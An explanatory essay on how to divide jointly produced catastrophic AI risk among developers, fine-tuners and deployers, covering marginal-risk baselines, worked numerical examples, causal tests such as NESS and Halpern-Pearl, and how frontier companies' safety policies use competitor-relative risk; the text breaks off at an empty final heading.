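# Attributing shares of jointly produced catastrophic AI risk to individual actors

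## Joint risk, the actors who produce it, and what a share means

Risk attribution means dividing a risk that several parties produce together into shares, one for each party. Economists do this with shared costs, banks with the losses their trading desks might incur, and courts with injuries that have more than one cause. In artificial intelligence (AI), the risk is of a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over AI systems, and the parties are the companies that build, adapt and sell those systems.

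The practical reason to try to attribute shares of the risk is that under a limit on the total alone, no developer knows how much risk it may create. Suppose a government accepts at most a 1% chance per year of an AI catastrophe. No single developer controls the total risk, so the limit can bind a developer only once someone sets an allowance for that developer. The allowances together must not exceed 1%.

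Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, that the overall level of risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one". It had earlier committed to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, date the change to February 2026. They accept that the collective action problem behind it is real, but worry that Anthropic has become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found similar language at two other large developers. Google DeepMind expects its framework to protect society only if all relevant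 organisations offer similar protection, and OpenAI makes its risk assessment depend on how other actors behave.

Other industries have divided a total risk limit under easier conditions. US rocket launches once had three separate limits of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how the industry replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, nearly the same total. All three hazards came from the same launch, so how the total was divided among them mattered little. Two proposals for AI also divide risk within a single organisation or system. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a developer's risk tolerance as a budget to divide among different capabilities, and *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical model for monitoring AI risk, splits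 a budget among datasets, hardware and models. *CENTRY* warns that if the risks of the parts do not add up exactly to the risk of the system, the budget must also cover the discrepancy. This also applies when a budget is divided among companies.

Radiation protection is a closer parallel because it has one ceiling for the total dose and another for the dose from an individual source. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (2007) limits the dose a person may receive from all regulated sources in planned situations, and sets additional constraints. A 2005 consultation draft from the commission applied such constraints to single dominant sources and let national authorities choose the exact value below a maximum.

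### Rivals in parallel and companies in a chain

Several actors can produce a risk together in two ways. Rival developers may work in parallel, each training its own system, any one of which could cause the catastrophe on its own. Or the actors may form a supply chain, in which the product becomes dangerous only after several of them have worked on it. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describes a typical chain: one company provides training data, a second trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples), a fourth deploys it, and a user then causes harm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) lists more actors, including infrastructure firms and intermediaries.

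Three of these roles illustrate the division. A *base-model provider* trains the general-purpose model. A *fine-tuner* adapts it. A *deployer* builds it into a product and decides who can use it, with which tools and behind which safeguards. Authors use these terms differently, which makes the literature on liability harder to follow. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the company that adapts a model the deployer and the firm that runs it the user. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers, and treats as a deployer whoever uses the system under its own authority (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

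Companies also change roles. Under the Act, a downstream company that alters a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk counts as its provider from then on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that firms such as Microsoft and Google hold several roles at once, and that there is no standard way to list who depends on whom.

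Knowledge, like control, is spread across the chain. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' limits and failure modes but not how customers will use them. Deployers customise the model for the settings where harm occurs, but are often smaller and less technically able. Users know their own purposes but may not know about flaws further up the chain. Some risks arise only when the companies' technologies interact, so they belong to no single link. In practice the two structures combine, since rival base models can each be used in many chains.

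### Four questions that share a word

In a hypothetical case, a base provider trains a model carefully and publishes its known weaknesses. A fine-tuner knowingly removes the safeguards, and a deployer sells the result without asking questions. The base provider's "share" could mean any of four things.

It could be a question about **causal share**, meaning how much of the risk exists because of what the base provider does, regardless of its care or intentions. Without the base model there would be nothing to strip or sell, so this share may well be large.

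**Blame** depends on what an actor knew, intended and could have done differently. Hilbert grades responsibility by how specific the actor's intention was, using dice as an example. The maker of a die with only one side knows how it will land. The maker of a fair die chooses only the odds, and is responsible for a harmful roll to the extent that it was foreseeable. The fine-tuner in the story carries more blame than the base provider, even if the base provider's causal share is larger.

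Courts decide **legal liability** by a rule. Hilbert separates three steps: attributing conduct to a party, asking whether it caused the harm, and apportioning liability. The rule for apportioning liability need not match anyone's causal share. If nobody can separate the contributions, joint and several liability may apply, which lets the victim collect the whole sum from one defendant. Hilbert also cites radiation-exposure compensation, which pays once the exposure is as likely as not to have caused the illness and resolves the remaining doubt in the claimant's favour.

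The fourth meaning is a **share of a permitted total**, or how much risk the base provider may create in future. This is a quota, and it can be set for reasons that have little to do with causation. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers consider each capability's expected benefits and their strategic priorities when allocating internal risk budgets. A regulator who applied the same reasoning across companies could allow more risk from a firm with useful medical products than from an equally dangerous firm without them.

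Most of the mathematical methods compute causal shares. Using those shares to assign blame, set damages or set quotas requires a further argument in each case. Hilbert's proposal, which apportions liability by how far each party's intent shaped the harmful output, deliberately combines causal share and blame.

A share of *risk* is assigned before a catastrophe, which may never happen, while a share of *harm* is assigned afterward. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) deals with harm. For each harmful event, it gives every party a number between 0 and 1 on each of several weighted dimensions of responsibility. The two kinds of share can differ even when the facts are clear. If three identical companies each run the same chance of a fatal accident, they have equal shares of the risk, but if only one then has the accident, that company caused all of the harm. For the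 worst catastrophes, only shares of risk are useful, because there may be no courts left to assign shares of harm.

### Coalition risk, baseline and full allocation

Most methods for computing causal shares start from an estimate of the risk for every possible subset of the actors. Call the full set of actors N. Any subset S is a *coalition*, a term from game theory that implies no agreement among its members. The *coalition risk* v(S) is the risk that would exist if only the actors in S were active, measured above a baseline:

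v(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

Here R(S) is the absolute risk with the members of S active and everyone else in N absent. R(∅) is the baseline risk, with no one in N active, so v(∅) = 0. The *total risk* to divide is v(N), and an actor's *stand-alone risk* is v of that actor alone. Risk can mean the probability of a catastrophe, the expected loss, or the average loss in the worst cases, as long as the meaning stays the same for every coalition.

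A method satisfies *full allocation* if its shares add up to exactly v(N). A regulator who wants to split a fixed total needs this property, because a smaller sum would leave part of the risk unassigned and a larger one would assign some of the same risk to several actors.

The baseline matters more than its place at the end of the formula suggests. Koessler and colleagues note that for many AI risks nobody has settled whether the baseline includes current AI systems at all, and if so, whether it includes the company's own systems or only those of its competitors. They warn that if estimates for risk thresholds included the systems that competitors will probably release, each company might behave recklessly in part because it expects the others to. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines, including human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's previous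 model and rivals' models. If the baseline keeps moving, absolute risk can rise across the industry without anyone detecting it. The choice of N raises a similar issue, because any developer left out of N becomes part of the background and its risk drops out of the sum.

Two actors are *substitutes* when each could cause the harm without the other. Their joint risk is then smaller than the sum of their stand-alone risks, because a catastrophe that both would have caused counts only once. They are *complements* when it takes both of them to cause the harm, and their joint risk then exceeds the sum.

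The standard formula for substitutes covers independent risks. If actor i causes a catastrophe with probability p_i, regardless of what happens to the others, then the chance that nobody in S does so is the product of all the terms (1 − p_i), and

v(S) = 1 − Π(1 − p_i)

Anterola and colleagues use the two-term version for a hacker who can enter a network through either phishing or a software flaw. When every step must succeed, they multiply the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the steps before it. This conditioning matters in a supply chain, where Hilbert cautions against multiplying the layers as if they were independent events, because each layer shapes the next.

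When the probabilities are small, the formula gives nearly the same total as adding them. Ten developers at 1% each produce a total risk of 9.56%, compared with 10% by addition, and for launch hazards of 30 in a million the difference is negligible. The independence assumption is more questionable. David Scott Krueger points out in a footnote to his post *Marginal risk is BS* that developers all use similar technology, so their outcomes may be strongly correlated. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the same ten developers would produce a total risk of 1%.

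### Example 1: three developers in a race

Both examples here are invented and small enough to work through by hand. The first comes from a reader's comment under a post in which Krueger argues against judging each developer only by the risk it adds to what others already create. The commenter calls the scenario oversimplified.

Three developers are trying to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Each independently has an 80% chance of reaching a system that could kill everyone. The first such system decides the outcome. It has a 10% chance of being aligned well enough to spare humanity, in which case it also keeps later, worse systems in check. There is a 90% chance that it is misaligned and the catastrophe follows. If only a coalition S of s developers is building, the probability of catastrophe is v(S) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2^s), which depends only on the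 coalition's size because the developers are identical.

| Active developers | Chance that at least one builds the system | Coalition risk v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Any one | 80% | 72% |
| Any two | 96% | 86.4% |
| All three | 99.2% | 89.28% |

The developers are substitutes, since two of them together produce a risk of 86.4%, far less than twice the 72% that one produces alone. The formula for independent risks applies here only to building the system. Applying it to the whole catastrophe, with 72% for each of three developers, would give 97.8%, because that calculation treats humanity's luck as if it were tested separately for each developer. In the example it is tested only once, so the risk can never exceed 90%, however many developers join.

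The table also holds the 80% and the 90% fixed when a rival appears or disappears, but they might change. The commenter concedes that the calculation ignores coordination among developers, and Krueger notes that more competition might encourage more risk-taking.

### Example 2: a chain of three companies

In the second example, a base-model provider B, a fine-tuner F and a deployer D form a chain. The figures are annual probabilities of catastrophe, in percent, and are not based on any measurement.

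| Coalition | v(S), % per year | What the entry describes |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.2 | The base model is available with its original safeguards, and a few skilled people could misuse it as it stands. |
| F | 0 | The fine-tuner has specialised data and no model to train on it. |
| D | 0 | The deployer has customers and an application with no model inside. |
| F and D | 0 | Together they still have no model. |
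| B and F | 0.6 | A version with dangerous specialist skills exists, but only a narrow circle can get at it. |
| B and D | 0.4 | The ordinary base model reaches a wide public, with tools that let it act. |
| B, F and D | 1.2 | The specialised version reaches the wide public, with the tools. |

The three companies are complements. F and D create no risk by themselves, but F adds 0.4 points to the 0.2 that B creates alone, and D adds 0.2. These amounts total 0.8 points, and another 0.4 appears only when all three companies are active. This last 0.4 is an *interaction term*, the part of a coalition's risk that none of its smaller subsets accounts for. It quantifies the kind of risk Reed and colleagues describe, which comes from the combination of technologies and not from one company's isolated decision.

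The table rests on two assumptions. The first is that no company lowers the risk, although a real deployer might do so by adding good filters. The second is that F and D can get a base model only from B, which is why the entry for F and D together is zero. If they could switch to a rival's base model, that entry would rise and B would no longer be necessary for the risk.

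## Comparing the world with and without one actor

The most direct way to measure an actor's causal share is to imagine the world without that actor and see how much less risk there would be. Actor i's *last-in marginal contribution* is

M_i = v(N) − v(N without i)

It has this name because it is the risk actor *i* would add by joining after everyone else. AI companies use a looser version of the idea called *marginal risk*, the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in some baseline world.

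To calculate the difference one actor makes, an analyst chooses the baseline, removes the actor and estimates the risk again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies these steps to large language models as a whole. It takes a harmful scenario, such as a cyberattack, and uses historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review to estimate each of the scenario's parameters for a world without language models. It then estimates how much the models add. The paper notes that this works differently for loss of control over AI, because there is no earlier level of risk to start from.

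Estimating the risk without one actor also requires an assumption about how the others would react. Example 2 assumes that the fine-tuner F and the deployer D can get a base model only from B. If they could switch to a rival's model and together create a risk of 1.0%, B's contribution would fall from 1.2 percentage points to 0.2, even though B had done nothing differently.

### Results on the two examples

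In Example 1, the total risk is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so each developer contributes 2.88 percentage points. The three contributions sum to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk.

The other 80.64 points come from cases in which at least two developers would have succeeded. Removing one developer helps only if that developer would have built the system and both rivals would have failed. The chance of this is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2%, and multiplying by the 90% chance of misalignment gives 2.88%. When two or three developers would have succeeded, removing one leaves another to build the system with the same 90% chance of catastrophe, so the method assigns the risk in those cases to nobody.

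A fourth identical developer would raise the total risk slightly, to 89.86%, but would cut each developer's contribution to 0.58 points. The gap between the summed contributions and the total is much smaller when the risks are small and independent. If ten developers each run a 1% risk, each contributes 0.91 points, and the sum of 9.14 points is close to the total risk of 9.56%. If the same ten risks were perfectly correlated, every contribution would be zero.

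Example 2 fails in the opposite direction:

| Company removed | Risk that remains, % per year | Last-in marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model provider B | 0 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuner F | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Deployer D | 0.6 | 0.6 |

These contributions sum to 2.6 points, more than twice the total of 1.2, because each portion of the risk is counted once for every company whose removal would eliminate it. The 0.2 points that B creates alone are counted once. The 0.4 points that require both B and F are counted twice, as are the 0.2 points that require both B and D. The 0.4 points that require all three companies are counted three times.

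Each figure still correctly predicts the effect of removing one actor. If D alone shuts down, the risk falls by 0.6 points. But adding the figures does not give the effect of removing several actors. Closing both F and D would lower the risk by 1.0 point, while their separate contributions add up to 1.4. In Example 1, closing two developers would lower the risk by 17.28 points, three times the sum of their separate contributions.

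### Attributable fractions

Epidemiologists express the same comparison as a proportion. The *attributable fraction* for a cause of disease is the proportion of cases that would not occur without it. They calculate it by subtracting the disease rate without the cause from the actual rate, then dividing the result by the actual rate.

The attributable fractions for several causes can add up to more than 100%. People with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, cannot properly break down phenylalanine, which is found in ordinary dietary protein. Untreated, the disorder leads to intellectual disability, but a special diet started soon after birth largely prevents this. The damage requires both the disorder and the ordinary diet, so the attributable fraction is close to 100% for each. Epidemiologists accept such totals because the fractions measure how much disease each intervention could prevent,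 and two different interventions can prevent the same case.

Each developer's contribution in Example 1 is 3.2% of the total risk, and these contributions sum to 9.7%. The companies' contributions in Example 2 are 100%, 67% and 50% of the total risk, which sum to 217%.

A proportion also doesn't show the size of the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

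### How the baseline changes the answer

The risk that exists with no actor active cancels out in the formula for M_i because it is part of both terms. M_i is therefore the difference in risk between the present world and the same world without actor i. Companies often make a different comparison, such as with their own previous model.

Example 1 shows how much the choice of comparison world matters if we also assume that each developer's system was weaker a year ago, with a 50% chance of reaching the dangerous level instead of 80%. The table shows how much one developer's current system adds to the risk relative to each of four comparison worlds.

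| Comparison world | Risk before | Risk with the current system | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 72% | 72 |
| All three developers' models from last year | 78.75% | 85.5% | 6.75 |
| Competitors' current models only | 86.4% | 89.28% | 2.88 |
| Competitors' current models and the developer's own previous model | 88.2% | 89.28% | 1.08 |

The same system adds from 1.08 to 72 points, depending on the comparison. The last row has the smallest difference because its baseline includes the 1.8 points that the developer's previous model already added. Only the third row shows the last-in marginal contribution.

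*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts baselines into two kinds. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

*Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, describes drawbacks of both kinds of baseline. A fixed historical baseline is consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and it ignores changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. A baseline that follows the market avoids both problems but lets total risk gradually rise. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers marginal risk generally preferable where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather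 than creating a new one, such as rogue AI.

### Marginal risk in company policies

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

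| Company | Relevant provision, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent ones. |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust security if its model's capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. |
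| Meta | It treats a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including models that anyone can download. |
| Amazon | It looks for a material increase over public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

Anthropic argued that it would add little to the risk in such a case. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to act. OpenAI set more conditions. It would have to rigorously confirm the competitor's release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

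Meta's test is an all-or-nothing version of the with-and-without comparison. If two companies release equally capable models and either model alone makes a threat scenario possible, the scenario would still be possible without the other, so neither model is critical under a literal reading of the test. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft's provision because it makes the company's risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

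Anthropic has since made the clearest policy change. Version 2.2, from May 2025, started with demanding safeguards and allowed the company to lower them if competitors did not keep up. Williams and Freund explain that under Version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic starts with a lower level of safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Its existing safeguards stayed in place.

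Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It has also promised to say when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is limited because other developers' models exist. The reports should therefore show both absolute risk and marginal contribution.

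If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

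Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Because it treats those risks as unavoidable, the comparison holds competitors' risk fixed. The policy is stricter where Anthropic has no close competitor. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model able to automate AI research, it promises to delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This fits Example 1, where a developer with no rivals contributes 72 points.

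Anthropic still makes some use of fixed baselines. In its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, the example of a comparison world is one with only the best AI models of 2023.

Other companies have also weakened their commitments or made them more conditional. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until June 3, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing competitors' behavior. The institute's reviewers, who included David Krueger, called this a "moving goalpost".

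### The case for the method

The last-in marginal contribution is the right number for a decision about one actor. A regulator considering whether to close F in Example 2 needs to know that closing it would reduce the risk from 1.2% to 0.4%. No rule for dividing the 1.2% among the companies would improve that prediction.

The method also needs relatively few estimates. For ten actors, an analyst needs eleven (the total risk and the risk without each actor in turn), while a method that uses every possible coalition needs over a thousand.

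Williams and colleagues add that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability, but a comparison can still be meaningful. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *MARIA* for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. They propose comparing the two directly, because the correct outcomes may be unknown or too expensive to establish.

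That argument is stronger for two systems that an organisation can run side by side than for a whole company. Nobody can observe the AI industry with one developer missing, so both risks in the subtraction are estimates, and their errors cancel only if they affect both estimates in the same way. If the 89.28% and 86.4% in Example 1 could each be wrong by one percentage point in either direction, the true contribution could be anywhere from 0.88 to 4.88 points.

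### Objections and replies

To show that weaker safeguards would add little risk, a company has to know what its competitor's model can do, how good the competitor's safeguards are, and how the total risk would change. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether its own model had passed the relevant capability threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models. Competitors may also keep their safeguards secret.

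A second dangerous model can add risk even when one is already on the market. Criminals may not know about the first model, may find it hard to use, or may do more damage by combining the two. Accidents, such as harmful medical advice, can become more common as more people use poorly protected models. Williams and colleagues suggest that if one risky model has a 1% chance of causing loss of control, two could double that chance. If the two risks are independent, the second model adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as it would alone.

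These criticisms apply to careless estimates of marginal risk, because a correct calculation of M_i would include the extra users and the combined use of both models. A similar reply applies to Krueger's analogy in *Marginal risk is BS*. He imagines a laboratory so insecure that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and asks whether a second, equally careless laboratory makes this acceptable. If the risks are independent, the first laboratory still adds 0.99 percentage points to the monthly risk, so the method would not make its risk look negligible.

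A more serious problem is that an actor's contribution can shrink because its competitors become more dangerous. In Example 1, suppose the other two developers raise their chances of building the system from 80% to 90%. The third developer's contribution falls from 2.88 points to 0.72, although its own work has not changed. If companies set their safeguards by this number, the least careful company effectively sets the standard for all of them. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

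Risk can also build up through steps that each look small. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds less than one point to the risk already present. A developer could add 4.5 points by making five releases of 0.9 points each. Krueger makes the same objection and adds that the number of developers multiplies the effect. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. He says a rule could instead limit how fast marginal risk may grow, but that he has not seen anyone propose this.

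A similar European transport rule requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The rule usually applies when a new system replaces an old one, as in railway signalling, so the total risk should not rise. But AI companies often release new models while older and rival models remain in use, and the total risk can then rise even if no new model is more dangerous than the last.

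Accumulation goes unnoticed because the baseline is reset after each step. Increases measured in sequence add up. In Example 1, the first developer to enter adds 72 points, the second 14.4 and the third 2.88, for a total of exactly 89.28. A regulator that kept a fixed starting point and a running total would notice the accumulation. But identical developers would receive very different shares depending on when they entered. The Shapley value addresses this problem by averaging over every order of entry.

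Krueger had also claimed that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter proposed Example 1 in reply. In that example the marginal risk is 31 times lower, and the commenter pointed out that the first developer accounted for most of the increase in risk. Krueger agreed that the original analysis was too naive and added a footnote saying so, but noted that it is more accurate when the risk is small. The earlier case of ten independent 1% risks supports that qualification.

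Another reply in the comments was that developers justify their work by the belief that their participation improves the odds of a good outcome, not by the claim that they add only a little risk. The method can represent this because a contribution can be negative. Suppose one developer in Example 1 has a 50% chance of building an aligned system instead of 10%, and that all developers who succeed are equally likely to be first. The total risk is then 76.05%, compared with 86.4% if that developer drops out, so its contribution is −10.35 percentage points.

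Krueger answered that he was criticising marginal risk as an institutional standard, not any individual's reasons. The distinction matters because the negative result depends entirely on the 50% figure, and a company that assesses itself has an interest in believing such a figure. Williams and Freund see a similar incentive in Anthropic's old escape clause, which would have encouraged the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not.

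### Forcing the contributions to add up

A regulator who wants the shares to add up to the total can multiply every contribution by the same factor:

rescaled share of i = M_i × v(N) / (sum of all the M's)

In Example 1, each developer receives 29.76 points. In Example 2, B receives 0.55 points, F 0.37 and D 0.28, for a total of 1.2. The contributions keep the same ratios as before, and the method now has full allocation.

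The rescaled numbers no longer measure how much the risk would fall if an actor left. Removing B still eliminates all 1.2 points of risk, not 0.55, and removing one developer in Example 1 still lowers the risk by 2.88 points, not 29.76. For substitutes, rescaling can also magnify errors. If an analyst overestimates one developer's contribution in Example 1 by one point, that developer's rescaled share rises by about six points.

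Rescaling can assign an actor part of a risk it has nothing to do with. Suppose that D, besides its role in the chain, alone creates a separate risk of 1.2 points, and that both risks are small enough to add. If the regulator rescales each risk separately, B's share remains 0.55 points. If the regulator combines them first, the total is 2.4 and the contributions are 1.2 for B, 0.8 for F and 1.8 for D. D's separate activity then raises B's rescaled share to 0.76 points, while D's share is 1.14 points instead of the 1.48 it would be if the risks were rescaled separately.

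The contributions cannot always be rescaled. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Removing the exposure at one mine would not have prevented the disease, so each mine's contribution is zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

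## Degrees of responsibility when no single actor made the difference

Suppose companies X and Y each publish a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, and an attacker uses both. Either model would have been enough. The attack would still have happened if only one company had released its model, so each company's last-in marginal contribution is zero. Yet it seems wrong to say that neither release caused the attack. Philosophers call such an outcome *overdetermined*. The asbestos case has the same structure, and so do the 80.64 points of risk in Example 1 that the with-and-without comparison assigns to nobody.

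Lawyers call this comparison the *but-for test*, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without the act. In the alternatives below, the analyst also imagines that the act did not happen, but holds different facts fixed.

### The NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test for tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, from an earlier idea of Hart and Honoré. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) reports that Wright counts something as a cause if it belonged to a group of conditions that actually held beforehand and was enough to produce the result, but would not have been enough without it.

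To apply the test, an analyst looks for a set of things that actually happened and were together sufficient to produce the harm, then checks whether the set would still be sufficient without the act in question. X's release and the attacker's decision to use it form a sufficient set, but the decision alone does not, so X's release is a cause. Y's release is a cause for the same reason. In the asbestos case, any two mines form a sufficient set and no single mine does, so all five are causes. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) notes that Wright calls this "weak" necessity, because the act has to be necessary only within one sufficient set, even if others exist.

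It is hard to define when a set of conditions is "sufficient" for an outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) discusses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. David caused the death, but the poisoning and the drinking also seem to form a sufficient set, which would make Claire's act a cause too. Wright's answer is that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect. Halpern objects that the poisoning and the drinking guarantee her death whether or not she is still alive at that point, so adding the condition does not make the set any more sufficient. And if that condition belongs in the set, it is hard to say why the absence of an antidote does not.

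Whether an actor counts as a cause can also depend on what the other actors could have done. In an example of Wright's, one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause an injury. If the larger polluter could only discharge everything or nothing, Halpern does not count the smaller discharge as a cause. If the larger polluter could have discharged 4 units, the other 13 would then have determined whether the injury occurred, so the smaller discharge does count as a cause. Similarly, an AI company that publishes a model for anyone to download makes something close to an all-or-nothing choice, while a company that sells access can restrict it by degrees. Whether a smaller rival counts as a cause could therefore depend on how the larger company distributes its model.

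### Changing some facts and freezing others

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more formal test in 2001. The analyst writes down a causal model, a list of variables with an equation for how each depends on the others. The analyst then asks whether the outcome would depend on the actor if certain other facts were different.

In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Under the original definition, the analyst may imagine that Billy does not throw. Whether the bottle shatters then depends on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. The same reasoning would make Billy's throw a cause, so Halpern and Pearl had to add variables for whose rock hits the bottle and restrict the changes an analyst may imagine.

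*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) made the restriction simpler and stricter. The analyst may no longer change other facts, only freeze them as they actually were. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If the analyst freezes that fact and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle still breaks without it, whichever facts the analyst freezes.

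Example 1 resembles this case, because the first dangerous system decides the outcome. If that system causes a catastrophe, its developer is in Suzy's position, and a rival that would have finished a month later is in Billy's. The case of X and Y is different because the attacker used both models. Under the 2015 definition, neither release alone is a cause, but the two together are, and each is part of that cause. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to such parts.

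Holding some facts fixed while changing others can mislead when one actor responds to another. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives the example of a bodyguard who can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard picks the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the analyst holds the poisoning of the wine fixed and moves the antidote there, the victim lives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death, even though the assassin would have switched drinks. A base-model provider that blocks one route to misuse is in the bodyguard's position if a malicious fine-tuner always takes another. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing no superfluous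 changes. Changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the bodyguard's choice no longer counts as a cause.

### Counting the changes

All these tests give a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the original Halpern–Pearl test into a number:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that an analyst must change before the outcome depends on this actor. An actor that is not a cause has degree 0.

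Their main illustration is an election with eleven voters. If the winner takes all eleven votes, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so each of those voters has degree 1. The table applies the same formula to releases, a supply chain and the asbestos mines.

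| Case | Other changes required (k) | Degree of each cause | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 vote | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |
| 6–5 vote | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Three releases, each sufficient | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Three-link chain, every link necessary | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Five asbestos mines, any two sufficient | 3 | 1/4 | 1.25 |

The formula gives every mine a positive number, where the with-and-without comparison gave zero. But the degrees have no fixed total. They sum to 1 for the three releases because each release is sufficient by itself, whereas in the chain they count the same harm three times, as last-in marginal contributions do.

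Degrees of responsibility are informative even if they don't add up to a fixed total. Chockler and Halpern also use them to check how well a system tolerates faults, where a degree of 1/3 means the system can survive two simultaneous failures. For the three releases, a degree of 1/3 means a regulator would have to stop the other two before stopping the third made any difference.

Halpern calls the definition "admittedly naive". One weakness is that it can ignore size. Suppose two voters support the winner, one with 1,000 votes and the other with one. If the larger voter could have split its votes 500–500, that one change would make the single vote decisive, so the smaller voter has degree 1/2. A tiny developer beside a dominant one could likewise receive 1/2. Halpern considers giving actors weights, or counting how many of the possible changes make an actor decisive. With blocks of 8 and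 3 votes, counting changes gives the smaller voter 3/8 instead of 1/2.

An actor can also lower its degree of responsibility by having a backup plan. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe an assassin who poisons a drink and would have tried again later if he had not poisoned it. Preventing the death takes two changes, so the assassin's degree is 1/2, compared with 1 for an assassin with no backup. By this measure, a company with a second dangerous model ready for release would be less responsible than a company with only one. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a family of measures that leaves the actor's own backup actions out of the count.

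### From a past event to a future risk

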